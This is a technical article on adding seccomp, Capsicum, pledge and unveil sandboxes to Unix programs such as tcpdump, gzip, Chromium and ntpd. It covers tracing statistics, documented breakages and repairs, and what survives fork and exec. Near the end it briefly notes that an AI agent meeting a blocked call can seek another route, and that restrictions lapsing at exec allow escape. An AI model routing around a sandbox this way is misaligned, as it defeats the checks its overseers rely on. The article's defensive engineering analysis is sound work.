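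The first version of the ChatGPT filter allowed every system call by default, which the developer noticed and corrected. With the corrected filter, the program ran for a few rounds and then stopped. The program calls `rename` to rotate its log when the log reaches 200 bytes, but the trace ended before that point, so the filter based on it didn't allow `rename`. The developer worked out the cause only after the researchers hinted that the program might behave differently later on. ChatGPT had only the trace, but anyone who read the source could have found `rename` in the function that rotates the log.

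Another developer's program died on `restart_syscall`, which the kernel uses internally to resume an interrupted sleep. The call appears nowhere in the program's source, and the developer could not reproduce the failure. The developer with the list of 22 was uneasy enough about such cases to leave the program running for the rest of the interview.

Only one developer restricted system call arguments as well, for example by allowing `write` only to the terminal and the two log files. Nobody changed the program to open files and connections before the main loop, which would have allowed a tighter sandbox. One developer said they would not rewrite a whole program just to use seccomp properly.

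Seven people are too few to show how often developers make each mistake, as Alhindi and Hallett acknowledge, and an hour under observation differs from normal work. But the participants were experienced users working on a very simple program, and larger programs have many more branches to overlook.

### How many traces are enough

Suppose a program performs some operation in a fraction *p* of its runs. If the runs are independent, *n* traced runs will all miss the operation with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an operation that occurs in 1% of runs, the probability that 100 traced runs all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they do miss it, a filter built from those traces would break one run in a hundred. If a thousand people used the program once a day, it would fail for about ten of them every day.

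For a 95% chance of seeing the operation at least once, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. This means *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1, so the developer needs 299 runs. For rare operations, the number of runs needed is close to 3/*p*, so an operation that occurs once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000. Programs also tend to have more than one rare operation. If there are ten, each occurring independently in 1% of runs, 299 runs have only about a 60% chance of including all ten.

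Real traces are often worse than this because they are not independent samples of how people use the program. In the usability study, each check adds a line of 28 or 30 bytes to the log, so the log passes 200 bytes after seven or eight checks, or roughly fifteen seconds. A ten-second trace that starts with an empty log never reaches `rename`, even if it is repeated a hundred times, but a single half-minute trace would have reached it. Varying the conditions can therefore help more than adding runs. A developer can trace long runs, full disks, lost connections and unusual options, all of which are easier to think of after reading the source.

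When tracing stops revealing new system calls, the program may still need others that the tests did not trigger. Wan and colleagues ran test suites on eight containers and found that the set of calls stopped growing within two minutes. The resulting filters allowed between 66 and 105 calls, compared with more than 300 under Docker's default. They caused no false alarms when the researchers tried the containers' core functions, which is encouraging for ordinary use.

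The number of behaviours seen only once is a better indication of when to stop collecting traces. *STADS* (2018) applies the Good–Turing estimate to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program many automatically generated inputs. The chance that the next input will reveal new behaviour is roughly the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs so far. In one example, a fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs on an image library and had seen 447 execution paths exactly once, so the estimate was about 7 in a million. The same calculation works for traces. If four system calls have each appeared in only one of 200 runs, the chance that the next run will reveal another new call is around 2%, and it is too early to stop. The estimate covers only the kind of input that the developer is sampling, so if every trace uses a valid file, it doesn't apply to damaged files.

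### What a trace can establish

A trace shows which calls a program made under certain conditions, but not whether the program needed them, and no number of traces can prove that it will never need another. But if a program completes *n* independent runs without violating its privilege list, the developer can be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than about 3/*n* of runs, as long as future use resembles past use.

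Canella and colleagues ran a website on a sandboxed nginx for six months, the longest such record. It handled about 100,000 requests without a violation. If we treat the requests as independent, the violation rate for that site was probably below 3 in 100,000. However, the filter came from static analysis and allowed 105 calls, more than twice the 48 traced during tests. A filter limited to those 48 might have led to violations.

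Any such limit applies to one build of the program on one kind of system. *Loupe* reports that one version of nginx made 48 different system calls with an old 32-bit C library and 51 with a newer 64-bit one, and the two sets differed by more than three calls. After an upgrade, the developer has to trace again.

These limits of tracing are tolerable for a fixed program, because when one user hits a call missing from the list of allowed calls, the developer can add it for everyone. Reading the source and static analysis work better than more tracing for finding calls too rare for the tests to trigger, because both cover code that has never run.

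## Which privileges can be dropped, and when

A program needs some of the privileges on the developer's list only briefly. `wc` has to open a file by path once, at the start, and after that it only reads and writes. Many Unix tools similarly begin by reading their options and opening files, sockets or devices, then move on to processing data. If a developer can find where set-up ends, the program can give up its set-up privileges there. The effort depends mostly on how clearly the two phases are separated. FreeBSD's `tcpdump` took two lines of code, while its `gzip` took 409 and a second process.

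### Two lines in tcpdump

`tcpdump` turns the user's search pattern into a packet filter, opens the device that delivers captured packets, and then loops, printing each packet as text. Watson and colleagues added a call to `cap_enter` just before the loop, and a line to report failure. The code that interprets packets then ran without access to the file system or new network connections.

They next listed the descriptors the process still held, using FreeBSD's `procstat` tool, which they had extended to show Capsicum rights. The process had full use of the user's terminal, so a hijacked `tcpdump` could have read what the user typed. Three more calls fixed this. In the 2010 prototype, the function for narrowing a descriptor's rights was `lc_limitfd`:

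```c
lc_limitfd(STDIN_FILENO, CAP_FSTAT);     /* no reading of keystrokes */
lc_limitfd(STDOUT_FILENO, CAP_FSTAT | CAP_SEEK | CAP_WRITE);
lc_limitfd(STDERR_FILENO, CAP_FSTAT | CAP_SEEK | CAP_WRITE);
cap_enter();                             /* the set-up phase ends here */
status = pcap_loop(pd, cnt, callback, pcap_userdata);
```

| Descriptor | What it refers to | Rights left in the work phase |
|---|---|---|
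| 0 | Terminal input | Look up its status |
| 1 | Normal output | Write, change position, look up status |
| 2 | Error messages | Write, change position, look up status |
| 3 | Packet capture device | All the rights it was opened with |

`tcpdump` had opened the capture device for both reading and writing, and the sandbox left both rights in place. Writing to such a device sends a raw packet, so a hijacked `tcpdump` could probably still have sent its own packets onto the local network. The early call to `cap_enter` also broke name lookups, because the C library opens the files it needs for them only at the first lookup.

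Speed was not a concern. Entering the sandbox took about 1.2 microseconds, and the researchers could measure no slowdown in `tcpdump`.

### Strengthening dhclient

`dhclient` asks the local network for the machine's address. It interprets complicated packets from untrusted sources, and it needs root privileges to configure the network and to open a raw socket, which can send and receive packets of almost any form. FreeBSD uses OpenBSD's version, whose developers had already split it into two processes. The program starts as root, opens what it will need, and creates a second process that keeps root privileges to configure the network. The original process, which reads the packets, then switches to an ordinary account and calls `chroot`, which makes one directory its whole file system.

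`chroot` restricts only file paths, so the packet-reading process could still try to use process numbers and system parameters, limited only by ordinary account permissions. Watson and colleagues blocked access to those namespaces with two lines of code like the ones in `tcpdump`.

However, the process kept the nine open descriptors that `procstat` listed. A hijacked `dhclient` could still use them to write false entries to the system log, change the machine's address lease file, and send packets through the raw socket. Capability mode blocks the socket's device-control calls, some of which reveal information about the system, but the researchers left its other rights in place. They suggested limiting the socket to sending and receiving. A larger change would make the process send its log and lease entries to another process, which could check their format before writing them.

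Both conversions also leave the process's memory unchanged, so an attacker who takes over in the work phase can find any password or key that the set-up phase read and did not erase.

### A second process for gzip

When `gzip` is given several files, it opens the first, compresses or decompresses it, writes the result to a new file, deletes the original, and moves on to the next. It therefore still needs to open and delete files by name after it has started processing data. If the first file is malicious and exploits a bug in the decompression code, the attacker takes over a process that still has those privileges. In a pipeline, `gzip`'s input and output are already open, so one call to `cap_enter` would probably be enough, but the program has to handle both cases.

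The remedy is to divide the program so that the risky code has a process to itself. Freeland (2025), in *Sandbox Your Program Using FreeBSD's Capsicum*, gives a general pattern, which looks roughly like this:

```c
pipe(p);
if (fork() == 0) {                  /* new process, sandboxed */
    cap_enter();
    answer = parse_untrusted_data();
    write(p[1], &answer, sizeof answer);
    exit(0);
}
read(p[0], &answer, sizeof answer); /* original process, unrestricted */
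```

`gzip` had an obvious place to divide. Its main loop handles the command line, opens files, and passes an input and an output descriptor to one of three functions that compress or decompress the data. Watson and colleagues moved these functions into a sandboxed process and replaced the direct calls with messages. Each message carries details such as the file's original name, along with the two descriptors, which allow only reading, writing and changing position. The sandboxed process cannot access any other file.

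The change added 409 lines, about 16% of the program's source code, mostly to pack and unpack the messages. It also introduced a bug that kept the user's chosen compression level from reaching the second process.

A process created with `fork` alone starts with a copy of its parent's memory and all of its descriptors. The sandboxed `gzip` instead used Capsicum's support library, which starts the new process with clean memory and only the descriptors that the program explicitly passes to it. This is safer than the approach in `tcpdump` and `dhclient`, but slower. Each run of `gzip` took about 2.4 milliseconds longer, whatever the file size. For files of around 512 kilobytes, the sandboxed and unsandboxed versions were within 5% of each other. The delay would be noticeable in a script that starts `gzip` separately for thousands of tiny files, though the script could pass many files to one run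 instead.

The overhead stays constant because the sandboxed process reads and writes the files directly through its descriptors. Watson and colleagues considered putting the sandbox boundary inside the compression library, so that every program using the library would benefit. But the library's functions take blocks of memory, not descriptors, so all the data would have had to pass between the two processes, and the overhead would have grown with file size.

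### Chromium and its six sandboxes

A browser keeps opening new resources and interpreting hostile data for as long as it runs. Yet Watson and colleagues sandboxed Chromium, which had 4.3 million lines of source code, with only about 100 lines. Its developers had already put the code that interprets web pages into separate renderer processes, originally to keep a crash in one page from bringing down the whole browser, and had later adapted the renderers for sandboxes on other systems. The main browser process already passed fonts to the renderers as open descriptors, the renderers returned finished pages through shared memory, and the processes had code for exchanging messages.

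The only significant change was to shared memory. Chromium on FreeBSD used an older kind, which processes find by number in a global namespace that Capsicum blocks. The researchers switched to the Mac version's code, which uses descriptors instead. The 100 lines of code then restricted the descriptors each renderer held and called `cap_enter`.

Watson and colleagues compared this with the five other sandboxes that Chromium had in 2010:

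| System and mechanism | Lines | What a hijacked renderer could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, user permissions | 22,350 | Servers on the internet, and files on many USB sticks |
| Linux, original seccomp | 11,301 | Any file the user could read |
| Linux, `chroot` | 605 | The network, and shared memory used by the window system |
| Mac OS X, Seatbelt | 560 | Locations that a separate policy file allowed, such as font directories |
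| Linux, SELinux | 200 | Everything in `/etc`, and the terminal |
| FreeBSD, Capsicum | 100 | The descriptors it had received |

The two longest sandboxes both had to forward blocked requests, and neither was the most restrictive. The Windows sandbox left the network open because Windows did not attach permissions to network sockets. A low line count can also be misleading. The short `chroot` version depended on a helper program with full root privileges, so a bug in it could have endangered the whole system.

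### Whether Capsicum shipped in Chromium

Chromium is the most impressive of the 2010 conversions, but FreeBSD users almost certainly never received the converted version. In January 2014 a Cambridge researcher asked the maintainers of FreeBSD's Chromium package about the Capsicum patches, noting that Chromium's developers had not adopted them. Ladan (2014), in *Status of sandbox/Capsicum support in the Chromium FreeBSD port*, replied for the maintainers and suggested raising the idea on Chromium's mailing list. Two years later Daroussin (2016), in *Chromium sandboxing on FreeBSD*, wrote that neither Chromium nor FreeBSD had integrated the patches. By then, FreeBSD's package needed 395 patches to run.

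In January 2023, sigsys made another attempt, submitting a patch with "rudimentary Capsicum support" for the renderers (*www/chromium*, 2023). The patch narrowed the rights on only the three standard descriptors, and sigsys did not know what other descriptors a renderer might receive or how dangerous they were.

More recent code also appears not to enter the sandbox. FreeBSD (2025) distributes a sandbox file for Iridium, a browser built from Chromium's source. The file limits the process's memory and can run a further set-up function, but it never calls `cap_enter`. A second, nearly identical sandbox file from FreeBSD (2025) does not call it either. This one creates a cache directory named "chromium", so it probably came from the Chromium package. The set-up function could enter the sandbox from another file, but given the earlier history that is unlikely.

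OpenBSD's Chrome package got a working sandbox. By 2018, according to Beck, it used pledge to restrict all five of Chrome's process types. Renderers, for example, could read files and exchange descriptors but could not open internet connections or write to new files.

### OpenBSD's ping and nc

Pledge lets a program give up privileges in groups and over several steps, so it also works for programs whose phases overlap a little. `ping`, which checks whether another machine responds, starts with root's power to open a raw socket and then switches back to the account of the person who ran it. This protects the system, but `ping` can still open that person's files. In an early OpenBSD example, when `pledge` was still called `tame`, the developers added a call after the option handling and socket set-up that removes this access. The call promises `stdio` and `inet`, and adds `dns` only if the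 user wants machine names in the output.

`nc` makes many kinds of network connection, and no single short list of promises would suit them all. Beck describes the solution as "a different pledge for each blade" of a Swiss army knife. The program reads its options first and then chooses its promises, as OpenBSD's *netcat.c* (2020) shows:

| What the user asked for | Promises | Files visible |
|---|---|---|
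| An ordinary internet connection | `stdio inet dns` | None |
| An encrypted connection | `stdio rpath inet dns`, without `rpath` once it has loaded its certificates | The certificate and key files |
| A connection to hand to another program | `stdio inet dns sendfd` | None |
| A local socket, which has a file path | `stdio rpath wpath cpath tmppath unix` | The socket's path, and in some modes a temporary one |

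For encrypted connections, `nc` can also save the other machine's certificate to a file. It opens that file while reading its options, so it can write the certificate later without a promise that allows creating files.

This approach fails when `nc` waits on a local socket for a single message and then replies. The sender's path is not available until the message arrives, so `nc` cannot use `unveil` in this mode, according to a comment in the code. The whole file system therefore remains visible to `nc` while it waits for a message from an unknown sender.

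`nc` normally also keeps `inet` after it has connected, so an attacker who takes it over could open connections to other servers. It needs the promise if the user has asked it to try several ports in turn, but with a single port it could in principle drop `inet` after connecting. A 2021 patch titled *OpenBSD* does this for the chat client catgirl. With the patch, catgirl promises `rpath`, `inet` and `dns` for the initial set-up, then drops `inet` and `dns` for the rest of the run. It keeps the promises for writing files and starting programs only if the user's options call for them. Before the patch, catgirl could run other programs even when its options ruled that out.

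### Three processes in ntpd

`ntpd` keeps a machine's clock accurate by asking time servers. It runs for months and needs the network throughout, so its developers gave each kind of work its own process. The process that talks to time servers is restricted to the `stdio` and `inet` promises, and it needs `inet` because it keeps opening new sockets (OpenBSD's *ntp.c*). A second process, which only looks up names, is restricted to `stdio` and `dns` (OpenBSD's *ntp_dns.c*), and neither process can set the clock directly.

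The master process can set the clock, and OpenBSD's *ntpd.c* (2024) shows how it prepares for its work phase. While it still has full access, it reads its configuration, starts the process that talks to the time servers, and opens the drift file, in which it records how fast or slow the clock runs. Then, just before its main loop, it restricts itself:

```c
unveil("/usr/sbin/ntpd", "x");      /* the only visible program */
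pledge("stdio settime proc exec", NULL);
```

From then on the master cannot open any of the user's files, but it can still update the drift file through the descriptor it already holds. The master needs `proc` and `exec` because `ntpd` can also check the time against trusted web servers, and the master starts a new copy of `ntpd` for each check.

The developers took years to get the list this short. In October 2015 the process that talked to time servers started those checks itself, so it needed `proc`. Theo de Raadt (deraadt 2015) proposed having the master start them instead, to improve accuracy and security. The developers made the change, and the master then needed `stdio`, `rpath`, `inet`, `settime`, `proc` and `id`. As they explained in a log headed *ensure that we load the CA certificates and use tls_connect_servername()*, the master needed `rpath` to load certificates, `id` to confine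 the processes doing the checks, and `inet` for those processes' web connections. A later version of OpenBSD's *ntpd.c* added `exec`, for a total of seven promises. By 2024 the developers had removed `rpath`, `inet` and `id`.

`pledge` was useful partly because it helped the developers redesign `ntpd`. When a process needed a promise that seemed out of place, they could see that it was doing work they could move elsewhere.

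### Where the set-up phase ends

Most of these programs can drop the privileges for obtaining new resources by name. Once `tcpdump` has its capture device, for example, it no longer needs to open files, create sockets or start processes. The privileges the programs must keep are mostly for using resources they already hold, which includes reading a descriptor, writing output and managing memory.

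If a program finishes obtaining resources by name before it first reads data that an attacker could have written, the developer can put the restricting call between those two points without taking away anything the program needs. `tcpdump` meets this condition, apart from its name lookups. So does `wc`, even with several files, if the developer changes it to open every file named on the command line before reading any.

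If the program has to keep obtaining things after it has started to read untrusted data, the developer can proceed in one of three ways:

- **Leave one privilege in place.** `ping` keeps `inet`, for example. This takes little work, but an attacker gets that privilege as well.
- **Narrow the choice in advance.** A program that will need unknown files from a known directory can open the directory during set-up, as gmid does. This fails if the location is unknown too, as in the mode of `nc` that replies to a stranger's path.
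- **Divide the program.** One process obtains things and another reads the untrusted data, as in `gzip` and Chromium. The process that obtains things has to check what the other asks for, or an attacker can simply ask it for the user's private key.

Freeland gives an example that combines several of these: a background program that relays messages between other programs and a hardware device. The program can open the device and its listening socket before entering the sandbox. But it must also signal whichever process made a request, and write to shared memory at a path which that process supplies. Neither can be set up in advance, so Freeland moves both tasks to a helper process outside the sandbox. Freeland thinks sandboxing only the dangerous part of a complicated program can be less work than sandboxing all of it.

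These examples probably make the work look easier than it usually is, because Watson and colleagues picked programs to illustrate different ways of using Capsicum, and Beck was presenting OpenBSD's successes. Watson and colleagues still called the difficulty of programming this way the largest single problem with Capsicum and similar approaches, since a developer has to decide where to divide a program and has no easy way to tell whether the division was right.

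## What breaks and how it is repaired

A retrofit can pass the developer's tests and still damage the program, because most tests exercise what the program does most often. The documented failures have four main causes.

| Cause | Case | What the user notices | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A library opens something after the sandbox has started | `tcpdump` looks up a machine's name | Numbers instead of names | A process outside the sandbox does the lookup |
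| A setting does not reach a new process | `gzip` loses its compression level | Unexpectedly fast runs | Send the setting along with the data |
| The developer overlooked a rare path | `scanelf` runs with an unusual memory setting | A crash | Allow one more system call |
| An update changes the program's system calls | Chromium runs with a new C library | Broken web pages | Allow a new argument |

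### Libraries that open files late

`tcpdump` doesn't look up a machine's name until after it has entered Capsicum's sandbox. The C library then tries to read `/etc/resolv.conf`, which lists DNS servers, and to contact one of them. Watson and colleagues found the fault by reading a `ktrace` log, which showed that the kernel had denied both the file access and the connection.

They blamed "on-demand initialisation", which lets software start faster by putting off work that it may never have to do. This happens in many different libraries, so a developer who reads only the program's own source will not see it. *CloudABI* (Schouten, 2015) gives three more examples: a program may read the time-zone file when it first prints a local time, load a locale (the conventions for a language and country) when it first needs one, and open `/dev/urandom` when it first needs random data. Schouten also found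 programs with many external libraries far harder to convert than small tools.

Without its time-zone file, a program usually just prints times in UTC. Losing access to random data is more worrying. In Schouten's sample code, a program that cannot open `/dev/urandom` instead uses the current time and its own process number, both of which an attacker can often guess. If the program makes keys or passwords this way, the sandbox has made it less secure without producing an error message.

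The simplest repair is hoisting, which means moving late initialisation to a point before the restrictions take effect:

```c
tzset();                                /* read the time-zone file now */
setlocale(LC_ALL, "");                  /* load the locale now */
rnd = open("/dev/urandom", O_RDONLY);   /* keep this for later */
cap_enter();
```

Every run now loads data that only some runs need, and a program that runs for months keeps using whatever it loaded at the start. The developer also has to know which library functions open files. Schouten suggested building the locale and time-zone data into sandboxed programs. Ordinary programs have good reason to load it at run time, since they would otherwise need rebuilding whenever a government changed its clocks.

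The C library in Schouten's CloudABI went further and omitted the functions that cannot work in a sandbox. A program that calls one fails to compile, which Schouten thought developers would find easier to fix than a fault that appears only at runtime.

### Casper

Hoisting cannot rescue name lookups, because `tcpdump` does not know which addresses to ask about until the packets arrive, and each question needs the network. Watson and colleagues switched to a resolver that passes the questions to a separate program on the same machine. FreeBSD later built a more general broker, Casper, whose services run outside the sandbox and do particular jobs for processes inside it. The manual page for its lookup service, CheriBSD's *cap_dns(3)*, has an example that works roughly like this:

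```c
casper = cap_init();             /* connect to Casper */
caph_cache_catpages();           /* load error messages now */
caph_enter();                    /* the sandbox starts here */
dns = cap_service_open(casper, "system.dns");
```

The process holds its connection to Casper as a descriptor, so it can still use the connection inside the sandbox. The second line is an example of hoisting. When a lookup fails, the C library may open a file of translated error messages, and a developer who tested only successful lookups would not discover this.

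A program can also restrict what it may ask Casper for. `tcpdump` only needs to turn addresses into names, so it can give up the ability to turn names into addresses. A hijacked `tcpdump` could not open its own connections, but it could probably still leak data slowly, because an address lookup goes to whoever runs the name server for that address range.

Casper was not ready when FreeBSD first sandboxed its own `tcpdump`. According to FreeBSD's *Sandbox tcpdump(8) using Capsicum's capability mode and capabilities*, the developers therefore turned the sandbox on only when the user gave the `-n` option, which switches off name lookups and which many people use anyway for speed. They also left `tcpdump` unsandboxed with two less common options, `-z`, which runs another program on each finished capture file, and `-V`, which reads a list of files to process.

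Some repairs in this version needed no broker. `tcpdump` can start a new output file whenever the current one gets too large or too old, so it opens the output directory before entering the sandbox and creates each file relative to that directory's descriptor. The developers also limited `tcpdump`'s access to the capture device to reading and one control operation, which reports packet statistics. A hijacked `tcpdump` could no longer send packets through the device, which was probably possible in the 2010 prototype.

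In December 2013, FreeBSD connected `tcpdump` to Casper. If the user wants addresses shown as names and `tcpdump` cannot reach Casper, it runs without the sandbox, and name lookup still works. On FreeBSD, `tcpdump` 4.9.2 still ran without the sandbox when used with `-z` or `-V`.

### Changing the C library and the kernel together

OpenBSD's developers maintain both the C library and the kernel, so they could repair late initialisation for many programs at once. The `stdio` promise includes `getentropy`, which returns random data without opening a file, and `sendsyslog`, which writes to the system log without opening a socket. According to OpenBSD's *pledge(2)*, the C library marks the sockets it opens for name lookups as `SOCK_DNS`. The kernel can then let a program that promises `dns` but not `inet` use those sockets.

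OpenBSD originally let every pledged program open the time-zone files, whatever it had promised. A comment in the kernel source gives the reason: "tzset() often happen late in programs". The exception applied to all code in the process, not only the C library, so a hijacked program could use it too. Alfredo Ortega found that an attacker with root access to OpenBSD could place symbolic links in the time-zone directory and use them to read other files from inside the sandbox.

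In March 2026 OpenBSD (2026) issued a patch that stops programs from using ".." to reach files outside that directory. Version 7.9 then moved the exceptions into a new system call, `__pledge_open`, which only the C library may use. *A quick look at __pledge_open(2)* (2026) lists the files this call can open, including the time-zone files for any pledged program. A process can read these files but cannot write to them or pass their descriptors to another process.

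The March patch also removed `tmppath`, a promise for creating temporary files, which `nc` had used in 2020. A program that still requests `tmppath` gets an error when it calls `pledge`. Developers had to fix 18 packages outside the base system, according to OpenBSD's change log (2026). In *OpenBSD Errata*, Bluhm (2026) warned users that they might have to update some packages before using the new kernel. A stricter rule can therefore break programs that other people maintain, even when the same developers control the kernel and the C library.

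### The lost setting in gzip

`gzip` keeps the compression level in a global variable, which the option-handling code sets and the compression code reads. When Watson and colleagues split the program into a main process and a sandboxed one, each process had its own copy of the variable. The main process set its copy to the level the user had asked for, but the sandboxed process kept using the value in its own. The compiler reported no error because both processes defined the variable correctly. The researchers noticed the bug only because the sandboxed `gzip` ran faster than the original, even though it had to start an extra process and send messages.

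The sandboxed `gzip` process starts with clean memory, so the program has to send it every setting explicitly, including the compression level. An ordinary `fork` after the option handling would have copied the level and hidden the failure to send it. The fix is to add the level to the message that already carries the file's name and descriptors. A developer can find other such settings by listing every global variable that the relocated functions read.

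An obvious test would have missed this bug, because a file that is compressed and then decompressed matches the original at any compression level. Comparing the compressed file's size with and without the sandbox would have been more useful. Capsicum's support library makes this kind of comparison easier because it lets developers switch sandboxing off and run the whole program as one process.

### Rare paths

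The system calls a program makes can depend on the user's environment. In a bug report to Gentoo (2022), the kernel killed `scanelf`, a tool that inspects compiled programs, when the user had set the C library to use larger memory pages. With that setting, the library calls `madvise` to tell the kernel about memory it has just obtained, and the sandbox did not permit the call.

Forgetting `rename`, as in the usability study, stops a program that should have continued. Forgetting `exit_group` does less harm because the program was about to stop anyway, although a script that checks how it ended will detect a crash.

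FreeBSD's developers dealt with `tcpdump`'s `-z` and `-V` options by leaving the sandbox off when either is used. This is fairly reasonable. The user chooses the options before any packet arrives, so an attacker on the network cannot switch the sandbox off. Only users of those options lose protection, though they may not realise it. The first FreeBSD version printed a message whenever the sandbox was on, so a careful user could notice when the message was missing.

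### Updates that change the system calls

Kerrisk (2017), in *Seccomp implications for glibc wrapper function changes*, describes a demonstration program that stopped working although nobody had changed it. Its filter checked for the system call `open`, but in version 2.26 of glibc, the usual C library on Linux, the function `open()` switched to calling `openat`. Kerrisk, who maintained the Linux manual pages, could find no explanation for the switch in the code or the note that came with it. The anonymity software Tor had a similar fault. Its sandbox permitted no `openat` calls, which broke file operations with newer versions of glibc, according to the release note *Minor bugfixes (linux seccomp2 sandbox)*.

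This kind of change breaks the program if the filter lists permitted calls, but if the filter forbids only `open`, the change breaks the sandbox instead, without a visible error.

A 2025 failure in Chromium had a longer chain of causes. Lothian (2025), in *www-client/chromium*, reported that some sites showed only Chromium's crash page after an update to glibc 2.41, and that the console complained about a missing font configuration file. The trace of function calls at the crash led somewhere else:

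1. Chromium started its font library, which read its settings with an XML parser.
2. The parser asked the C library for a random number.
3. The new C library used a faster method, which needed a small block of memory.
4. It requested the memory through `mmap` with a flag that lets the kernel discard the contents when memory runs short.
5. Chromium's filter permitted `mmap` but not that flag, so the kernel killed the process.

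The flag did not appear in glibc's source either, because the kernel supplies it to the library at run time, so reading the code of Chromium and all its libraries would not have revealed the problem. Such failures are a drawback of precise filters, since a filter that allowed `mmap` with any arguments would have kept working. Gentoo's developers patched their Chromium packages the next day, and then had to patch Qt's web engine, which had the same fault.

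The people who maintain a program often cannot predict such changes. A maintainer of a large, decades-old code base said in a discussion that included Salaün (2023, *sandboxing,of upstream programs by distros*) that the team did not know which system calls its own software needed, because users could build it with different libraries and load plugins into it. Linux distribution packagers know which libraries are present, but another participant pointed out that the system calls needed could still change when someone updates a different package.

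Sometimes developers repair the program by loosening its sandbox. Justine (2022), who brought a version of `pledge` to Linux, had to allow `sendmsg` and `recvmsg` because of how glibc looks up names. Those calls can also pass descriptors, so a program that only needed to look up a name gained a way to receive files from other processes. Two other C libraries did not need the extra calls.

The kernel's developers can also make the repair, if nobody else reasonably could. Linux has a tracing feature that reports when a function in a running program returns. Since Linux 6.11, this feature has made the traced program perform a special system call, `uretprobe`. No application's code contains that call, so no application's filter allowed it. Birger (2025), in *seccomp*, reported that programs in Docker containers crashed as soon as the traced function returned. Birger's five-line patch made the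 kernel accept the call whatever a filter specifies. When Torvalds merged the patch into Linux, the merge message described it as "really a work-around". In August 2025 the kernel's developers added the same exception for a second tracing call, `uprobe`, with a patch by Olsa (2025), in *seccomp*. Because of these exceptions, applications don't each need a separate fix, but a filter no longer lists every system call a process can make.

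### Returning an error or killing the program

Firefox's developers have used both responses to the same fault. In October 2025 diannaS, in *Crash in [@ __fcntl64_nocancel_adjusted] (F_DUPFD_QUERY)*, reported crashes in the process that decodes video. The graphics library Mesa had begun using a new kernel operation to check whether two descriptors refer to the same open file. Firefox's filter permitted an older way to do this but not the new one.

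In Nightly, the test version of Firefox, a blocked call kills the process. The crash became one of the ten most common on Nightly, although the reports came from only 18 installations, one of which had sent about 3,000. Other versions return ENOSYS, the error for a nonexistent system call. Mesa went back to the older method when it received this error, so people using those versions should have been able to keep watching videos without noticing a problem. Developers learned about the gap early from the Nightly crashes, but the crashes were disruptive enough that one Nightly user recommended switching off the video sandbox. A Firefox developer suggested a setting that returned errors instead of killing the process, which left the sandbox on.

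Returning an error works this well only if the calling code handles that error sensibly. An ordinary program can respond only in the ways its developers wrote, while an AI agent can look for another route. Ubuntu's *test -x fails inside shell scripts in containers* describes a failure that began when a new version of glibc made the shell use a newer system call, `faccessat2`, to check whether a file is executable. The sandbox around the containers blocked the call and returned EPERM, "operation not permitted". The shell then reported that a working program could not run, so a script that needed the encryption tool `gpg` failed. A similar report to Red Hat suggested that the underlying fault might be returning EPERM instead of ENOSYS, which would have made glibc use the older call.

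The developers of runc, the program that starts Docker's containers, changed it to choose between ENOSYS and EPERM by system call number. Linux mostly numbers new calls in order, so if a call's number is higher than any in the filter, runc treats the call as newer than the filter and returns ENOSYS. According to Sarai, one of the developers, a call left out on purpose still gets EPERM. The rule can be wrong, because someone may list one new call in a filter and overlook another with a slightly lower number, which then gets EPERM.

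An ignored error can also be dangerous. In June 2000, Sendmail (2000) warned of a Linux bug that let ordinary users gain root access through the mail server. `sendmail` started with root's powers and then called `setuid` to switch to an ordinary account. A flaw in how Linux divided those powers let any user start `sendmail` without the power to switch accounts. The call then failed, but `sendmail` did not check for failure, because the call had always succeeded for a root process. It kept running as root while doing work for the user, so removing one privilege from the program let the user exploit the rest. Linux now requires an unprivileged process to call `prctl` before installing a seccomp filter, which prevents this kind of attack.

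Adding `pledge` to OpenBSD's `iked`, which negotiates keys for encrypted network connections, exposed a harmless bug that had gone unnoticed. When one of its processes printed the configuration, it tried to read `/etc/protocols` to look up protocol names. `chroot` already confined the process to a directory without that file, so it printed a number instead and continued. `pledge` did not allow the process to open any file, so the same attempt now killed it. The developers then moved the printing into another process, and the names appeared as intended, according to flak's *going full pledge*, a 2015 post on an OpenBSD developer's blog.

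juliank (2017), in *The inherent fragility of seccomp()*, proposed a sensible compromise for Linux. The developer goes through the system calls that exist at the time, permits those the program needs and makes the others stop it with a clear report. Any call added to Linux later gets ENOSYS. Mistakes in the developer's own list then show up quickly, and a library that tries a new call can usually go back to the old one. The compromise would not have saved Chromium, whose filter rejected a new argument to an old call, unless the developer treated unfamiliar arguments in the same way.

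### How patch stopped running ed

`patch` applies a file of changes, called a diff, to source code. Some diffs consist of commands for the old text editor `ed`, and `patch` used to apply these by running `ed`. A line beginning with an exclamation mark can make `ed` run any other program, so a malicious diff could run commands on the user's machine. `patch` had a filter for such lines, but a cleverly written diff could get past it, and OpenBSD issued a security fix in 2015.

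`patch` called `ed`, so under `pledge` it would have needed permission to start other programs, which is a lot of access for a tool that edits text. OpenBSD's developers removed the call and wrote code that carries out the few necessary `ed` commands inside `patch`. According to flak, the bug would never have existed if `pledge` had arrived a year earlier.

According to the blog post, an external policy would probably not have helped. Policies for systrace, an older OpenBSD tool for restricting programs from outside, usually allowed whatever a program normally did, and `patch` normally ran `ed`. The developers could remove `ed` because they could change the program as well as the policy.

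## Programs that run other programs

OpenBSD's developers could remove `ed` from `patch` because `patch` needed only a few of `ed`'s commands. But a shell has to start whatever program the user names, and a build tool such as `make` starts compilers and scripts that its developers have never seen. Shells and build tools are the closest Unix equivalents to an AI agent's tool process. Anyone who sandboxes one has to decide what happens to the restrictions when it starts another program.

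### What survives fork and exec

Unix starts a program in two steps. When a user types `sort notes.txt`, the shell first calls `fork`, which creates a second process with a copy of the shell's memory and descriptors. The new process then calls `exec`, which replaces the shell's code and memory with those of `sort`. The process keeps its environment variables and every open descriptor that the shell did not mark for closing.

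Alhindi and Hallett report that child processes inherit the restrictions of seccomp, Landlock and Capsicum but not those of pledge. Pledge's restrictions are lost at `exec`. A process that has only forked keeps its parent's restrictions, according to the manual of SerenityOS, which has its own version of `pledge`.

| Mechanism | After `fork` | After `exec` |
|---|---|---|
| seccomp | Same filter | Same filter |
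| Landlock | Same rules | Same rules |
| Capsicum | Still in the sandbox | Still in the sandbox |
| pledge | Same promises | No restrictions, unless the parent set promises for the new program |
| unveil | Same visible paths | By default, the whole file system |

If restrictions lapse at `exec`, an attacker can escape by starting another program. Suppose a hijacked process cannot open files but can run `cat`. If `cat` starts without restrictions, the attacker can use it to print the user's private key.

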